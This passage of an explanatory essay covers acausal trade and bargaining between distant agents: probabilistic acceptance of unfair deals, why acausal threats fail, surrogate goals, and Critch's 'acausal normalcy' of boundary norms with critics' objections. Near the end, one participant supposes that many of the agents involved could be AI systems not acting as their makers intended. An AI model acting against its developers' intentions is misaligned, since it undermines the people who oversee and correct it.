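Another proposal is to accept an unfair demand just rarely enough that the other agent gains nothing by making it. Suppose agent 1 considers full cooperation fair and accepts deal 2 with 75 per cent probability. By insisting on deal 2, agent 2 then gets 1.875 on average, less than the 2 it would get from the fair deal. Agent 1 averages 0.375, which is better than nothing. Critics reply that agent 2 may have fixed its demand before working out that it would meet this policy. The policy still limits the damage in that case, but it also requires agent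 1 to have some idea of what is fair, and agent 2 may disagree.

### Threats

Distant agents that can trade might also be able to threaten each other. A trade leaves both parties better off than if neither had thought of the other, but a threat leaves its target worse off, so the target has a reason not to be the kind of agent that responds to threats.

A threat at a distance would work only under demanding conditions. The target would have to work out on its own that a particular threatener exists, what it wants and what it will do if the target refuses. The threatener would have to predict that the target will reach these conclusions and give in because of them. It would also have to be willing to carry out the threat even though doing so would leave it worse off and the target would never see whether it did.

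Suppose a threatener gains 3 if the target complies and loses 1 if it has to carry out the threat. The target complies with probability *x* if the threatener adopts a policy of threatening, and would do the same thing without the policy with probability *y*. The policy then gains the threatener 3(*x* − *y*) − (1 − *x*) on average. If the target ignores threats, *x* equals *y* and the first term is zero, so the threatener can't gain from the policy. A threatener that predicts the target correctly therefore won't adopt it.

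There are other reasons to ignore a threat that one has only imagined. One can just as easily imagine a second threatener that demands the opposite. A threatener would also do best if the target believed the threat and the threatener never put any resources into it. To rule out such a bluff, the target would need to understand precisely how the threatener decides, and it can't get that understanding from a vague picture of a hypothetical being.

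A threatener could still make a mistake, or commit to its policy before finding out how the target would respond. Refusing leaves the target worse off in that case, but giving in would make threats worthwhile in many others. Critch, who has proved theorems that bear on acausal trade, believes careful reasoning shows that merely thinking about the subject poses no serious danger. Some participants in the same discussions agree that such threats probably don't work on people but still worry about threats between far more capable agents.

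A target might also make threats less harmful. It could give a delegate an additional goal that matters to nobody else, and have the delegate respond to threats against this goal as it would to threats against its real goals. A threatener would have the same leverage, but carrying out the threat would do no real damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces this idea, the forerunner of safe Pareto improvements, to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016 and a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann, who called it a surrogate goal. Between distant agents, a surrogate goal would work only if the threatener could infer that the target has one.

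### Norms instead of trades

Critch argues that distant civilisations would mostly settle on norms that any of them could derive, a view he calls "acausal normalcy". These one-to-one bargains would matter less, so he considers them the wrong starting point.

He gives three reasons. Arguments require fewer resources than simulations, because an argument about what others will conclude can support itself without an endless regress, as Payor's lemma shows. Producing something that many civilisations value is also more efficient than serving one partner's unusual tastes. Finally, besides trading, each civilisation has some influence over what the whole group tolerates, for instance by refusing to take part in certain kinds of deal.

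The process he has in mind resembles moral philosophy. A civilisation asks whether beings would support a norm if they reflected on it and knew that others were reflecting on it too. When a norm is common, it becomes a focal point for what others should accept, and their acceptance makes it more common.

Critch's main candidates are norms about boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. He contrasts one such norm, "Get my consent before entering my home", with a norm of following each season's fashions, which most people would consider less important. Anyone can see a boundary, so it is easy to imagine many others thinking about the same norm. On a larger scale, a civilisation might need another's consent before visiting it or filling the other's region with copies of itself. Critch also expects the norms to permit survival, because most species that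 exist want to go on existing and wouldn't agree to a rule against it.

One reader asked why civilisations wouldn't instead work out exactly what they value and merge their goals into one. Critch replied that merging raises questions about boundaries from the start. The parties must decide whether to maximise the product of their gains, as Nash's bargaining solution does, or the sum, and how to deal with a party that has exaggerated its preferences to get more. His reply shows that a merger needs prior rules, but not that distant civilisations would all arrive at the same ones.

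A norm of leaving others alone could still help with bargaining by suggesting a disagreement point, namely what each civilisation would have if nobody interfered with it. But the norm wouldn't determine how to divide the gains from further cooperation, so agents could accept it and still fail to choose between deals 1 and 2.

### Objections to acausal normalcy

Critics doubt that people can tell from Earth what the norms would be. Human moral philosophy reflects human biases and circumstances, while norms shared across the universe would also depend on conditions that nobody here knows about. One critic argues that if most civilisations hated logarithmic spirals, there would be a norm against them, and humans would break it without knowing. The same critic finds the emphasis on boundaries plausible but notes that it has little mathematical support so far. The critic also doubts that proofs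 are the right model, because searching for them is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond FairBots in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Another reader finds no convincing argument that the result would look normal. A civilisation that took distant agents seriously might spend most of its resources on them, which would seem very strange from the outside. A third reader doubts that dealings among all possible civilisations follow any general pattern. If they don't, an agent might need an accurate simulation of each partner, and it wouldn't help that arguments take little computation.

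The objection from unequal power seems to me the hardest to answer, because it applies even if every civilisation can derive the same norms.

The usual reason to be considerate is that others will be considerate in return, but this matters less to an agent that has little to fear from anybody. People respect one another's boundaries partly because they would otherwise meet resistance, and a much stronger agent might not meet enough resistance to matter.

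It is also unclear whose agreement counts. Powerful civilisations might not consider humans advanced enough to be party to the norms, or might regard the way humans treat animals as a defection that allows others to defect against humans in return. Civilisations that expand aggressively would end up with the most resources, and so perhaps the most influence over which norms prevail. Another participant suggests that many of the agents involved could be AI systems that do not act as their makers intended, which would make the outcome even harder to predict.

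Critch accepts part of this. He says such norms are not laws of physics, that people break them all the time, and that AI systems would probably not discover and obey them automatically. His claim is therefore about what distant civilisations could agree on if they reflected, and it leaves open how many would reflect or comply.
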